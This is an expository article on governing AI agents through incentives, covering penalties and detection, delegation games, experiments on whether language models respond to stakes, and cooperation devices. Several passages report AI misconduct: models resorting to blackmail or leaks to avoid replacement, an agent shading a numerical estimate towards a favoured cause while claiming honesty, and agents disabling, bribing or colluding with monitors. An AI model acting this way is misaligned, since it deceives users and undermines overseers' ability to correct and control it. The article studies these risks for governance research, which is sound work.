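# Game-theoretic governance structures for AI systems and their limits

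## What it means to govern AI systems by incentives

Game-theoretic governance of AI systems means setting rules so that each system best serves its own goals, whatever they are, by behaving well. Institutions have long governed people in this way. A tax authority, for example, can use audits and fines to make honesty cheaper than cheating for most taxpayers, even though it cannot make them honest people. Researchers now propose similar arrangements for AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as placing orders, running code or negotiating. Some proposals concern many agents dealing with one another, and others concern a person or company dealing with an AI system whose goals nobody can determine by examining how it works.

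Incentives are attractive because people can use them to control AI systems without first understanding how the systems work inside. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) compare the designer to an auctioneer, who can raise money without knowing how a bidder's brain arrives at a bid.

The theory began with Leonid Hurwicz, an economist at the University of Minnesota. In 1960 he described a mechanism as a game in which participants send messages and a fixed rule turns the messages into an outcome, and in 1972 he added the notion of incentive compatibility. *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007), the Nobel Prize's public account of the award he shared with Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson, gives both dates. V. N. Burkov founded a parallel school in Moscow in 1969. According to Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and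 Active Systems Theory*, researchers in the two traditions at first did not cite each other. Computer scientists took up the subject later. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) names Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994), on automated negotiation, and work by Nisan and Ronen (2001). It also complains that recent research on language-model agents has rebuilt parts of the theory without its impossibility theorems. Groups now pursuing the theory for AI include the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which funded Bergemann and colleagues and sets out open problems in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford.

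### Players, payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theory describes a situation by its players, their available strategies and their payoffs. A strategy specifies what a player does in each situation it may face. A payoff is a number that expresses how much a player values an outcome. For an AI system, this number need not represent a feeling or even an inner goal. Bergemann and colleagues allow preferences to be read literally as rewards, or payoffs to be read as shorthand for choices coherent enough to look like the pursuit of something.

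In the prisoner's dilemma, the standard example, two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the first player's payoff and then the second's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| First player defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If the other player cooperates, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating; if the other defects, it gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for a player whatever the others do. When both defect, they get 1 each. This is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing its strategy alone. Both would be better off cooperating and getting 2 each, but either could then gain by defecting.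 A social dilemma is a game like this, in which each player gains by defecting even though all would be better off if all cooperated.

Some equilibria involve no dominant strategy. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, each does best to keep left if the other keeps left, and right if the other keeps right, so "both keep left" and "both keep right" are both equilibria. A set of rules can likewise have a good equilibrium and a bad one, and the designer then has to consider which one the players will reach.

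*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on the prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs and on three other social dilemmas. Without further rules, the models defected throughout, regardless of their size or whether they reasoned before answering.

### Mechanisms and private information

A mechanism is the set of rules that a designer chooses for a game. The rules specify what each participant may do or say and what outcome follows. In his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) distinguished these rules from the game as a whole, which also includes the participants' payoffs. In an election, for example, the rules determine which candidate wins, and each voter's payoff is how they feel about the winner. Legislators can change the rules directly, but they can affect payoffs only through the rules.

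Tewolde and colleagues use the word a little differently, for devices that modify an existing game without removing any of its moves or adding value from outside. Two examples are contracts, which are enforced agreements that make payments between players depend on what they do, and mediators, which are third parties with a published plan who can move on behalf of players who choose to let them.

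Choosing good rules is much harder when the designer does not know everything about the players. A player's type is what it privately knows about itself, such as its aims and abilities. The Nobel Prize account illustrates the problem with the example of a piano that Erika owns and Peter might buy. Neither knows what the piano is worth to the other. Suppose it is worth $500 to her and $600 to him, so any price in between would leave both better off. Erika still has reason to ask for more than $500, and if she asks for $650 there is no sale. Having both name a price at once and splitting the difference does not help, because she will overstate her valuation and he will understate his. If each valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and their bids rise linearly with their valuations, then even in the best equilibrium the piano is sold only when Peter's valuation exceeds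 Erika's by at least 1/4.

A mechanism is incentive compatible when each player does best by reporting honestly and doing as asked. Some auctions achieve this for reports alone. If the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays if it wins, so bidding its true value is a dominant strategy. AI agents make the problem harder because they act as well as report. Bergemann and colleagues therefore define an AI agent's type as its preferences and its capabilities, which are the actions it can carry out and the information it can obtain. In their model, the designer has to deter an agent from misreporting its type, from reporting truthfully and then disobeying, and from misreporting and then disobeying.

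### The expected penalty

The simplest governing rule is a penalty for misconduct. Enforcers rarely catch every offence, so what matters to a player is the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it. Write *g* for the gain from breaking the rule, *p* for the probability of detection and *F* for the penalty. A player that cares only about its average payoff will comply when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

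In the prisoner's dilemma above, defecting earns a player 1 more than cooperating, whatever the other does, so *g* = 1. If a monitor detects a quarter of all defections, the penalty has to exceed 4. Suppose the designer sets it at 5, which makes the expected penalty 1.25. A lone defector expects 3 − 1.25 = 1.75, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. A player that defects against another defector expects 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, less than the 0 from cooperating. Cooperation is now the dominant strategy. But if the monitor detects only one defection in ten, the expected penalty falls to 0.5, and defection is dominant again unless the designer raises the penalty above 10.

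Monitors also raise false alarms. If a cooperating player incurs the penalty with probability *q*, the deterrent effect depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. With a detection probability of 0.25 and a false-alarm probability of 0.1, a penalty of 5 has a deterrent effect of 0.75, which is too little. The designer would need a penalty of about 6.7.

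Jeremy Bentham noted the basic formula in 1789. Lawyers and economists often put it to a slightly different use. In an example on the legal reference site FindLaw, an act does $1,000 of harm and enforcers catch one offender in four, so the best fine is $4,000. The offender then faces an average cost of $1,000 and goes ahead only if the act is worth more to them than the harm it does. That fine puts a price on the conduct, but a designer who wants to stop the conduct altogether has to make the average penalty exceed the offender's gain, which may be far larger or smaller than the harm.

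The modern treatment of deterrence goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker argued that a severe penalty with a low chance of detection is the cheapest deterrent, because detecting offenders costs much more than making the penalty severe. Polinsky and Shavell's *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2005) examines complications to this rule, including errors, corruption and offenders who misjudge the odds.

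### Payoffs, options and aims

A penalty leaves an agent free to defect but makes it worse off if it does. The designer can instead remove the option. Hurwicz recalls tribes in what is now Washington state that left a culprit without a boat on an island too far out to swim ashore, so they needed no guards. The counterpart in computing is a check that blocks forbidden commands. The designer can also try to change the agent's aims, which for an AI system means training or instructing it to have better ones.

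Changing payoffs is the only purely game-theoretic method here, since it leaves the player's aims and options as they are. Ghoroghi observes that a sanction works only on an agent that values what the institution controls, whereas a blocked command does not execute whatever the agent values. But changing payoffs does not depend on everyone's goodwill, while cooperative prompts and training, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, rely on well-meaning users and developers to apply them. In a prisoner's dilemma, a single agent without such training can get a payoff of 3 and leave its partner with 0. Ghoroghi treats good dispositions and enforced rules as complements, which seems right because a designer who has improved an agent's aims can use smaller penalties.

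Governing by incentives is not sharply separate from imposing bans or training a system. Bergemann and colleagues treat a ban as the extreme case of a reward schedule, in which an action is either allowed or not. In most economic models the players' preferences stay fixed, but a developer can modify an AI system's preferences in response to what it has done. AISI notes that a system aware of being in training may want to avoid this modification. Changing the system's preferences is then a move in the game that the system has reason to respond to.

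### Delegation games and two kinds of failure

An agent's principal is the person or body it acts for. Rules can govern dealings between a principal and its AI agent, or between the agents of different principals. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) models both relationships together. In a delegation game, each principal hands its decisions to one agent, and the agents play a game with each other. The model keeps the agents' payoffs separate from the principals'.

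In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car gets 6 for taking the motorway and 2 for taking the beachfront road, but if both cars take the same road, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beachfront. The motorway is the dominant choice, meaning it pays more whatever the other car does, so both cars take it and get 3 each. Their total is 6, but it would be 8 if they took separate roads. This is a failure of cooperation, in which agents work badly together. In a failure of control, an agent does not serve its principal, for instance when a car takes the motorway although its passenger would rather see the sea.

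Either failure can come from clashing preferences or from incompetence, so Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each with a maximum of 1.

- Individual alignment compares the preferences of an agent and its principal, and runs from 0 for opposite preferences to 1 for identical ones.
- Individual capability is the share of the attainable payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. An agent that could get anything from 2 to 6 and gets 5 scores 0.75.
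- Collective alignment measures how close each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the group.
- Collective capability measures how far the agents rise above their worst equilibrium towards the best outcome open to them. Fully competent players who average 1.5 each in the prisoner's dilemma, halfway between 1 and 2, score 0.5.

Control without cooperation can be nearly worthless. Even when every agent shares its principal's preferences exactly and pursues them without error, the only equilibrium may provably forfeit almost all the possible gain. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each principal 100, lone defection gives 101, and the other payoffs are unchanged. Defection is still dominant, so two perfectly loyal agents both defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of 100.

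In simulations with small random games, the authors varied one of four measures at a time and held the others at 0.9. The principals' welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the authors attributed to how easy it is to coordinate in such small games. Collective alignment set an upper limit on the principals' welfare even when conditions were otherwise ideal. Agents that are fully loyal, competent and good at cooperating reach an outcome that no principal could improve on except at another's expense. Even then, total welfare may not be as high as possible, because the agents may weigh the parties differently from how the principals would.

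Incentives can make a capable but disloyal agent act as its principal wishes, and they can change a social dilemma so that cooperating is in each agent's own interest, but they can't help a car that is unable to work out the best route. Disloyalty is also not the usual problem at present. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but predicts that this will change once agents act for many different people, organisations and other agents with unknown objectives.

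### Six assumptions

Hurwicz argued that an equilibrium does not enforce itself, because a player at equilibrium has no better legal strategy but may have a better illegal one. In the prisoner's dilemma with a penalty of 5, a defector might disable the monitor, bribe it or refuse to pay, and none of these moves is in the payoff table. Hurwicz called the game that includes them the true game, and considered the rules successfully enforced only if illegal strategies are less attractive in it than legal ones. He also noted that much economic analysis assumes that the players have the information they need, that someone enforces contracts and that nobody colludes. For AI systems, it is useful to separate six assumptions and test every proposal against them.

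1. Responsiveness: the players react to incentives, so that a change in payoffs changes what they do.
2. Knowledge: the designer knows enough about the players' payoffs to set rewards and penalties at the right size.
3. Observation: the designer, or someone who reports to the designer, can see the conduct that the rules are about.
4. Commitment: the designer keeps its word about what will follow from each action, and the players expect it to.
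5. Enforcement: someone is able to impose the consequences on a player that would rather escape them.
6. Independence: the players make no side deals that defeat the purpose of the rules.

The inequality for the expected penalty depends on all six. The designer needs knowledge to estimate *g* and observation to keep *p* above zero. Without enforcement and commitment, *F* does not deter the player. If the monitor is itself an AI system, a side deal between monitor and player brings *p* back to zero. If the player does not respond to incentives, the inequality cannot be used to predict what it will do.

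Several of the problems on AISI's agenda concern whether these assumptions hold. The institute asks how AI systems with limited powers of reasoning will depart from textbook strategies, how to stop agents from colluding with the systems that monitor them, and what changes when an agent can make a promise credible by showing its code. It also asks how to set rules for a system that may be able to take actions its designer has not thought of. A result from economics favours paying the agent a fixed share of what it produces in that case, but it assumes that none of the unknown actions could severely harm the principal.

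## Whether AI systems have incentives to work on

Responsiveness has to be settled before the other five assumptions, because a penalty cannot deter a player whose conduct does not depend on it. People who design rules for other people can largely assume responsiveness, since people want the money that a fine takes from them. It is less obvious what an AI system wants, or what it means to say that it wants anything.

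### Three readings of "AI preferences"

Bergemann and colleagues offer three readings of an AI system's preferences, including a literal one and an as-if one. On the literal reading, a system's preferences are the tendencies it acquires in training, when developers score its actions and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. On the as-if reading, preferences are shorthand for stable and consistent choices, which an observer can predict by supposing that the system maximises some quantity, whether or not anything inside it corresponds to that quantity.

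The normative reading concerns what a capable agent should look like. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. It will pay a small fee for each swap for an option it prefers, so after three swaps it holds what it started with and has paid three fees. Bergemann and colleagues expect strong AI systems that compete in markets to have preferences coherent enough to avoid such losses.

These readings support different conclusions about incentives. The literal reading traces a system's preferences to its training, but training is so complicated that developers often can't tell what it reinforced. The as-if reading can be tested, but a good summary of a system's past choices may not predict how it will react to a fine. The normative reading is a forecast, so it gives designers little help with the systems in use today.

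### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

The best-known test of the as-if reading is *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assembled 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 18 open and 5 proprietary language models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because the order of the options can affect the answer, the researchers presented pairs in both orders and recorded how often a model chose each outcome.

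They then looked for a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. Their version allows for noise by giving each outcome *x* a bell curve of values with mean *μ*(*x*) and variance *σ*²(*x*). The probability that the model picks *x* over *y* is then

*P* = Φ( (*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*²(*x*) + *σ*²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, the model should pick the better one about 84% of the time. The test is whether numbers fitted to some of a model's choices predict its other choices.

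The models' preferences became more consistent as the models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle like the one that costs an agent three fees, compared with a quarter if the choices were random. Larger models also valued lotteries closer to the average value of their prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Of these results, this one is closest to conduct, but the choices were hypothetical.

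Some of the fitted preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. The designer of a governance structure therefore can't infer an agent's payoffs from its developer's intentions.

The designer also cannot assume that an AI system's preferences stay fixed. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) measured how often models chose a premium option when the prompt presented a purchase as a pleasure or as a practical matter. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium option with the pleasurable cue. Calling the purchase a special treat rather than a normal one raised the rate by 248%, while paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%. Bergemann and colleagues accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt and that their results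 can be read as conditional on it. Payoffs therefore depend on both the agent and its instructions, so whoever writes the instructions can make a penalty that worked elsewhere ineffective.

Asking a system what it cares about is not a reliable way to find out. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, gave models four kinds of medical case. For each patient, they asked for the probability of illness and, separately, whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The two answers reveal how a model weighs errors. If deferral is set aside, a model that treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm should diagnose illness whenever the probability exceeds one in five. The models were largely but not perfectly consistent. All of them struggled to describe the weights their decisions implied, and to adopt different weights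 when a prompt specified them.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate

An outcome that a system prefers in pairwise choices is an incentive only if the prospect of it changes how the system does its work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They repeated the pairwise choices with seven models and fitted utilities that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they entered the models in a writing competition with four tasks: essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund an outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Panels of three AI judges compared the entries without seeing the promise.

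Entries written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that produced a winner, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. When the models were told that the competition mattered and that they had to do well, their entries won 76.8% of the time, with a reliable effect in 25 of the 28 combinations.

Zhou and Ackerman rule out several alternative explanations. The plain instruction had an effect, which shows that the models had room to improve and that the judges could detect improvement. Neither larger gaps in utility nor letting the models reason before writing their essays helped. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a prompt with nothing at stake.

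The models may not have believed the sponsor, in which case the experiment tested the commitment assumption as much as their responsiveness to incentives. But they did not entirely ignore the promised consequences. When the sponsor's cause was harmful, their entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no cause attached. The researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to avoid, so the models may have been acting on a trained aversion rather than weighing outcomes. The researchers did not test the latest frontier models, and other preferences might motivate models where the ones tested did not.

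Other evidence suggests that models do respond to what is at stake. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Most models shifted their estimates at least somewhat towards the side that favoured the good cause. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just under the threshold of 40 million, while repeatedly saying that its answer was honest. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. The biases were often small and varied between developers.

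One possible reason for the difference is that the estimate directly determined where the money went, whereas Zhou and Ackerman's models had to write better in the hope of winning. This probably does not fully explain the difference, because models also adjusted their effort in the money-transfer experiment. Together, the experiments show that models' values can affect their conduct, but not yet that a designer can control that conduct by offering or threatening consequences. For ordinary work, direct instructions currently seem more effective.

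### Rewards in training and incentives in deployment

A "reward" works differently in training and in deployment. In training, developers use the reward score to adjust the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and the system need not know about the score or want it. In deployment, the weights usually stay fixed, and a fine can then affect the agent's conduct only if the agent knows the rule, sees that it applies to what it is about to do, and cares about the result.

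As Bergemann and colleagues point out, a developer can increase an agent's reward without spending any money. A fine in deployment, however, has to take away something the agent values.

Deterrence requires foresight, which the usual measurements of preferences leave out. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares ten standard choice tests with behaviour in games, notes that the tests consist of one-shot decisions. They therefore don't measure how far ahead a model plans or how heavily it discounts the future, both of which matter a great deal when the penalty comes after the offence.

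### The rational offender in training

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply Becker's model of the rational offender to training, where the agent need not weigh gains against punishments. They call an agent "incentivized" towards a behaviour only when the training signal makes that behaviour more likely.

Their set-up has a solver model that answers questions and an auditor model that decides whether to send an answer for a check that uses more resources. Let *p* be the probability of an audit, *F* the reward the solver loses by being caught instead of passing, and *g* the solver's gain from a persuasive wrong answer. Training pushes the solver towards good answers when *p* × *F* > *g*, the usual condition for an expected penalty to deter.

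In the simplest version of that condition the chance of detection is fixed. Here the auditor is learning as well, and it loses its reason to audit as the solver improves. Suppose the auditor earns *C* for catching a bad answer, pays *A* for every audit and loses a further *L* for a false alarm. Auditing pays only while the share of good answers is below

(*C* − *A*) / (*C* + *L*).

With *C* = 10, *A* = 1 and *L* = 2, the threshold is 75%. If *g* = 1 and *F* = 4, then in the only equilibrium the solver answers well 75% of the time and the auditor checks 25% of answers. Raising the penalty *F* to 10 cuts the audit rate to 10%, but the share of good answers stays at 75% because it depends only on the auditor's payoffs. To raise that share, the designer has to pay the auditor more for catching bad answers or make auditing cheaper.

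This equilibrium is also generally unstable, so two models in training may not settle there. Agarwal and colleagues therefore let a controller change the rewards as training proceeds. The controller tries eight reward tables and increasingly favours those that lead to good results on the designer's scale, where an undetected wrong answer is the worst outcome and abstaining is better than guessing wrong.

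The method was tested on programming problems with a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote code or abstained, and the auditor wrote a test meant to expose a bug or let the code pass. On held-out problems, the proportion of wrong solutions fell from 61.9% to 28.6%. It stayed at around 60% with fixed rewards or with a solver trained alone. On 400 problems from another benchmark, the proportion was 56.75% with the adaptive method and 84% with a simple fixed reward. This was partly because the adaptively trained solver abstained much more often, and it solved fewer problems overall than the one trained with the fixed reward. Each figure comes from a single training run.

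The method needs a way to check conduct. Code is unusually easy to check because a computer can run it against tests, as the researchers acknowledge. For business advice or a safety argument, the check might be a debate between AI systems or an AI judge, and either can be wrong. Training then rewards whatever passes the check, including errors the judge misses. Developers who want good behaviour where nobody can check it have to rely on what the system has learned carrying over to those cases. This again raises the question of the system's dispositions, which the economic approach was supposed to avoid.

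Once training ends, the solver abstains because it was trained to, so removing the auditor would not make it start guessing. This makes the result more robust than deterrence in one respect, but it provides little evidence about whether a finished agent would respond to a fine.

### Kolt's case against incentives built for humans

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), by a legal scholar at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, covers finished AI agents. Principals traditionally control human agents by designing incentives beforehand, monitoring the work and imposing consequences afterwards. Kolt argues that all three methods work poorly on AI agents.

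Incentive design relies on self-interest, which AI agents arguably lack. Kolt quotes Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey's remark that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to make an agent care about its own finances, but that would give it a conflict of interest with its principal, which is the problem incentives are meant to solve. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail through incompetence rather than disloyalty, as when a customer-service agent misstates a company's policy, and a bonus would not prevent such mistakes.

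AI agents are hard to monitor because they work quickly and at large scale, and because in some tasks, such as running an online shop, good decisions are hard to tell from bad ones. Human supervisors also have to judge systems built to outperform them. AI monitors could keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Kolt concedes that AI agents are in some ways easier to monitor than human agents, since developers can make them keep detailed records and can run experiments on them that nobody could run on employees.

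The most basic difficulty is enforcement. By default, AI agents do not explicitly value money or freedom, so it is unclear what effect fines or imprisonment would have on them. Shutting an agent down may harm those who depend on it, and an agent built to value its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

### Assets, memory and copies

Even an agent that wants money can't pay a fine if it owns nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma with a monitor that detects a quarter of defections, the penalty has to exceed 4 to deter defection. If the agent controls only 2, its expected penalty is at most 0.5, which is too small. A designer could require a deposit of more than 4 before the agent takes part. If the agent's principal provides the deposit, the penalty falls on a person or company that does respond to money and can replace or retrain the agent. The rule then governs the principal, so it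 hardly matters whether the agent itself responds to money.

To be deterred by a penalty, an agent needs to know the rule when it acts. Its operator can put the rule in the prompt, so the agent does not need to remember earlier tasks. It does need some record of a punishment to learn from it. If it starts each task without that record and is not retrained, it will behave after a fine exactly as it did before. A delayed penalty can also fail to deter, because an agent that cares only about finishing today's task has no reason to avoid a suspension next week.

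Copying makes it hard to say who the player is. As Kolt notes, developers can duplicate a trained system as often as they like. If an enforcer suspends only the copy that offended, the operator can start another within seconds, so the sanction has little effect. Suspending every copy of the model is a much heavier penalty, and the enforcer needs to catch only one offence to impose it. If copies of the same model commit 500 offences and a monitor independently catches each with a probability of only 1%, the chance that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%. But this deters a copy only if what happens to the others affects its decisions, and the penalty also falls on customers whose copies did nothing wrong. The enforcer must also be able to recognise the same model when it returns under a new name.

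### The case for the principal-agent model

In *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) take the opposite position to Kolt on whether the economists' remedies apply. They consider systems in which a supervisor (a person or an AI agent) assigns subtasks to other agents. They argue that such a system is a principal-agent problem if the agents have information the supervisor lacks and goals that conflict with the supervisor's.

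The information gap is easy to establish. Each agent has access to material that the supervisor does not see, much of the agent's computation cannot be understood from outside, and a supervisor that checked everything would lose the benefit of delegating. As evidence of conflicting goals, Rauba and colleagues cite experiments reported by Anthropic, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or to achieve their goals.

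Economists divide the resulting problems into hidden action, where the principal can't see what the agent does, and hidden information, where the principal can't see what kind of agent it has. Rauba and colleagues divide scheming, the covert pursuit of goals that the principal does not share, in the same way. When an agent quietly works against its principal now, the problem is hidden action. When it behaves well until it has gained trust and access, the problem is hidden information, because the agent is concealing what kind of agent it is.

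Their remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. In their example, a mine owner can't see whether a worker makes an effort. Effort raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one third to two thirds, and without a find the mine yields $500. If the owner offers a $100 bonus for a find, effort raises the worker's expected pay by about $33. If the effort costs the worker less than that, the bonus raises the owner's expected profit from $1,000 to about $1,433.

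They respond to the objection that language models are not rational by arguing that people aren't either. They add that developers explicitly train models to optimise objectives, so the assumption of rationality may fit models better than it fits people. This is the weakest step in the argument, because training a system to optimise one objective does not mean that other rewards will motivate it. Zhou and Ackerman's models had also been through such training, and the prospect of an outcome they ranked highly did not improve their work.

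The rest of the position doesn't depend on AI systems having incentives. Kolt also uses principal-agent theory to diagnose the problems, and Rauba and colleagues' remedies include restricting which outcomes are possible, which works whether or not the agent wants anything. Audits and tests of an agent's type are still needed because of the information gap, even when the agent's errors are unintentional.

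The replacement experiments complicate both sides' arguments. They suggest that some consequences in deployment do affect how AI systems behave, contrary to the simplest version of Kolt's argument. But the models responded to the threat of replacement by attacking the people who could carry it out, much as Kolt warns of agents that value their own freedom. A heavier penalty gives such an agent more reason to escape enforcement as well as more reason to obey.

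## Four ways to make cooperation pay: repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Suppose that AI agents do respond to payoffs, as an agent might when its user tells it to earn as much as it can. Such an agent defects in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A fine can change that, but selfish players can also do best by cooperating if they meet repeatedly, see each other's records, hand their move to a mediator, or sign a contract. All four devices require responsiveness, but they differ in how far they rely on the other five assumptions. The examples below use the payoffs from the earlier table, which are 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 3 and 0 when one player defects against a cooperator.

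### Repetition

When the same two players keep meeting, each can make its cooperation depend on what the other did before. The harshest way to do so is a strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until somebody defects, then defect in every later round. Suppose both players use it, and that after each round another follows with probability δ. A player that always cooperates expects to earn

2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2 / (1 − δ).

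A player that defects at once gets 3 in that round and 1 in every later round, or 3 + δ / (1 − δ) in total. Cooperating is at least as good when

2 / (1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ / (1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/2.

A defector gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so defection has no net gain if the players can expect at least one more round. With δ = 0.8 they can expect four more, and a player earns 10 in total by cooperating but only 7 by defecting.

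The threat is credible because, once both players are defecting, neither gains by cooperating alone. Game theorists call an equilibrium subgame perfect if the strategies remain an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including those reached only after a player has deviated. Grim trigger is subgame perfect when δ is at least 1/2, but it fails if the players know which round is the last. They will defect in that round whatever has happened, so cooperating in the round before earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

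This calculation is the simplest case of the results known as folk theorems. If the players care enough about future payoffs, repetition can support any achievable average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure by itself, which here is 1. Some of these arrangements are unfair. For example, the second player might always cooperate while the first defects in every third round. The first then averages about 2.33 and the second about 1.33, which the second accepts because it would otherwise get 1.

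Grim trigger is also unforgiving, since a single misread move ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, a milder strategy, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It did particularly well in the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Tewolde and colleagues prove that players don't need a complete memory. A record of recent rounds can be enough for an equilibrium, although a player may then prefer not to carry out its threats. For example, with δ = 0.8 and a record of three rounds, a defector gains 1 and then loses at least 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 = 1.95.

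Repetition needs no outside enforcement, because the players punish each other. It does need observation, since each player has to see what the other did. It also needs a demanding kind of responsiveness, since an agent that ignores future rounds will defect today. Finally, it needs independence, because retaliation also lowers the punisher's own payoff by 1 per round, so after a defection both players would gain by agreeing to resume cooperation. A player that expects this agreement has little reason not to defect.

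### Reputation

An agent in a large market may never meet the same partner twice, so a partner it cheats can't punish it later, but other agents can if they see its record.

A record that lists only an agent's own moves does not distinguish cheating from punishment. An agent that defected in its last round may have cheated an honest partner, or it may have carried out the punishment of a known cheat that keeps everyone else honest. Its next partner may therefore mistake a punisher for a cheat and defect against it.

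In this game, punishing a defector never lowers the punisher's payoff in the current round, because against a partner that is going to defect, defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 0. The punisher loses out later, when new partners misread its record, so it may prefer to leave punishment to others. In game theory, a first-order free rider benefits from cooperation without contributing, and a second-order free rider leaves others to punish such players. An agent that cooperates with everyone is a second-order free rider. It keeps a clean record, but it makes cheating profitable because it never punishes defectors.

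A rule known as standing, which Tewolde and colleagues take from the economist Robert Sugden, lets players punish a cheat without losing their own good standing. Every player starts in good standing and loses it only by defecting against a partner in good standing. Two players in good standing cooperate, and any other pair defects. If everyone else is in good standing, a cheat gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round, so cooperation again requires δ ≥ 1/2. If half of all potential partners have already lost their good standing, a cheat loses 1 in only half of later rounds, and the threshold rises to 2/3.

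This rule needs a lot of information. Whether a defection was justified depends on the partner's standing, which depends on what that partner did earlier and to whom, and so on back to the first round. Tewolde and colleagues use this full history to prove that reputation supports cooperation in subgame perfect equilibrium. With only a list of each partner's own past results, they prove a weaker result, in which the threats need not be credible. People seem to manage with simple rules based on a partner's own moves, and researchers disagree about how much more a reputation system should report.

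Reputation therefore depends above all on observation, including accurate reports of encounters a player did not witness. If newcomers start in good standing, a cheat can recover its position by returning under a new name. The independence of raters matters too, because two agents that rate each other can trade false praise. As with repetition, no outside enforcer has to collect a penalty, because partners punish a cheat by defecting against it.

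### Mediators

In the prisoner's dilemma, a suitable mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate their moves to it, and defects on behalf of a lone delegator. Delegating is then a third option:

| | Second player delegates | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player delegates | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| First player cooperates | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
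| First player defects | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player delegates, delegating earns 2 and defecting earns 1. Otherwise, the two options earn the same. Delegating always earns more than cooperating directly. It is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than another option and sometimes better. A player can see that delegating is safe without trusting the other player or predicting its move. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, though, because a player that switches to delegating while the other defects still gets 1.

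Navigation services are one application. The two self-driving cars described earlier got 3 each when both took the motorway, but would have got 8 in total on separate roads. If both subscribed to the same navigation service, it could toss a coin to decide which car takes the motorway. If only one subscribed, the service would send it by motorway. Two subscribers would then average 4 each, while a car that stayed outside the service would get at most 3.

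Cooperation is more fragile in larger groups. In one of Tewolde and colleagues' games, three players each decide whether to put one unit into a pool, which grows by half before the players share it equally. They get 1.5 each if all contribute and 1 each if nobody does. A mediator that contributes only when all three delegate to it gives each player a reason to delegate, but one faulty or stubborn agent ends cooperation for everybody. If the mediator contributed on behalf of any two delegators, the third player could keep its unit and get 2.

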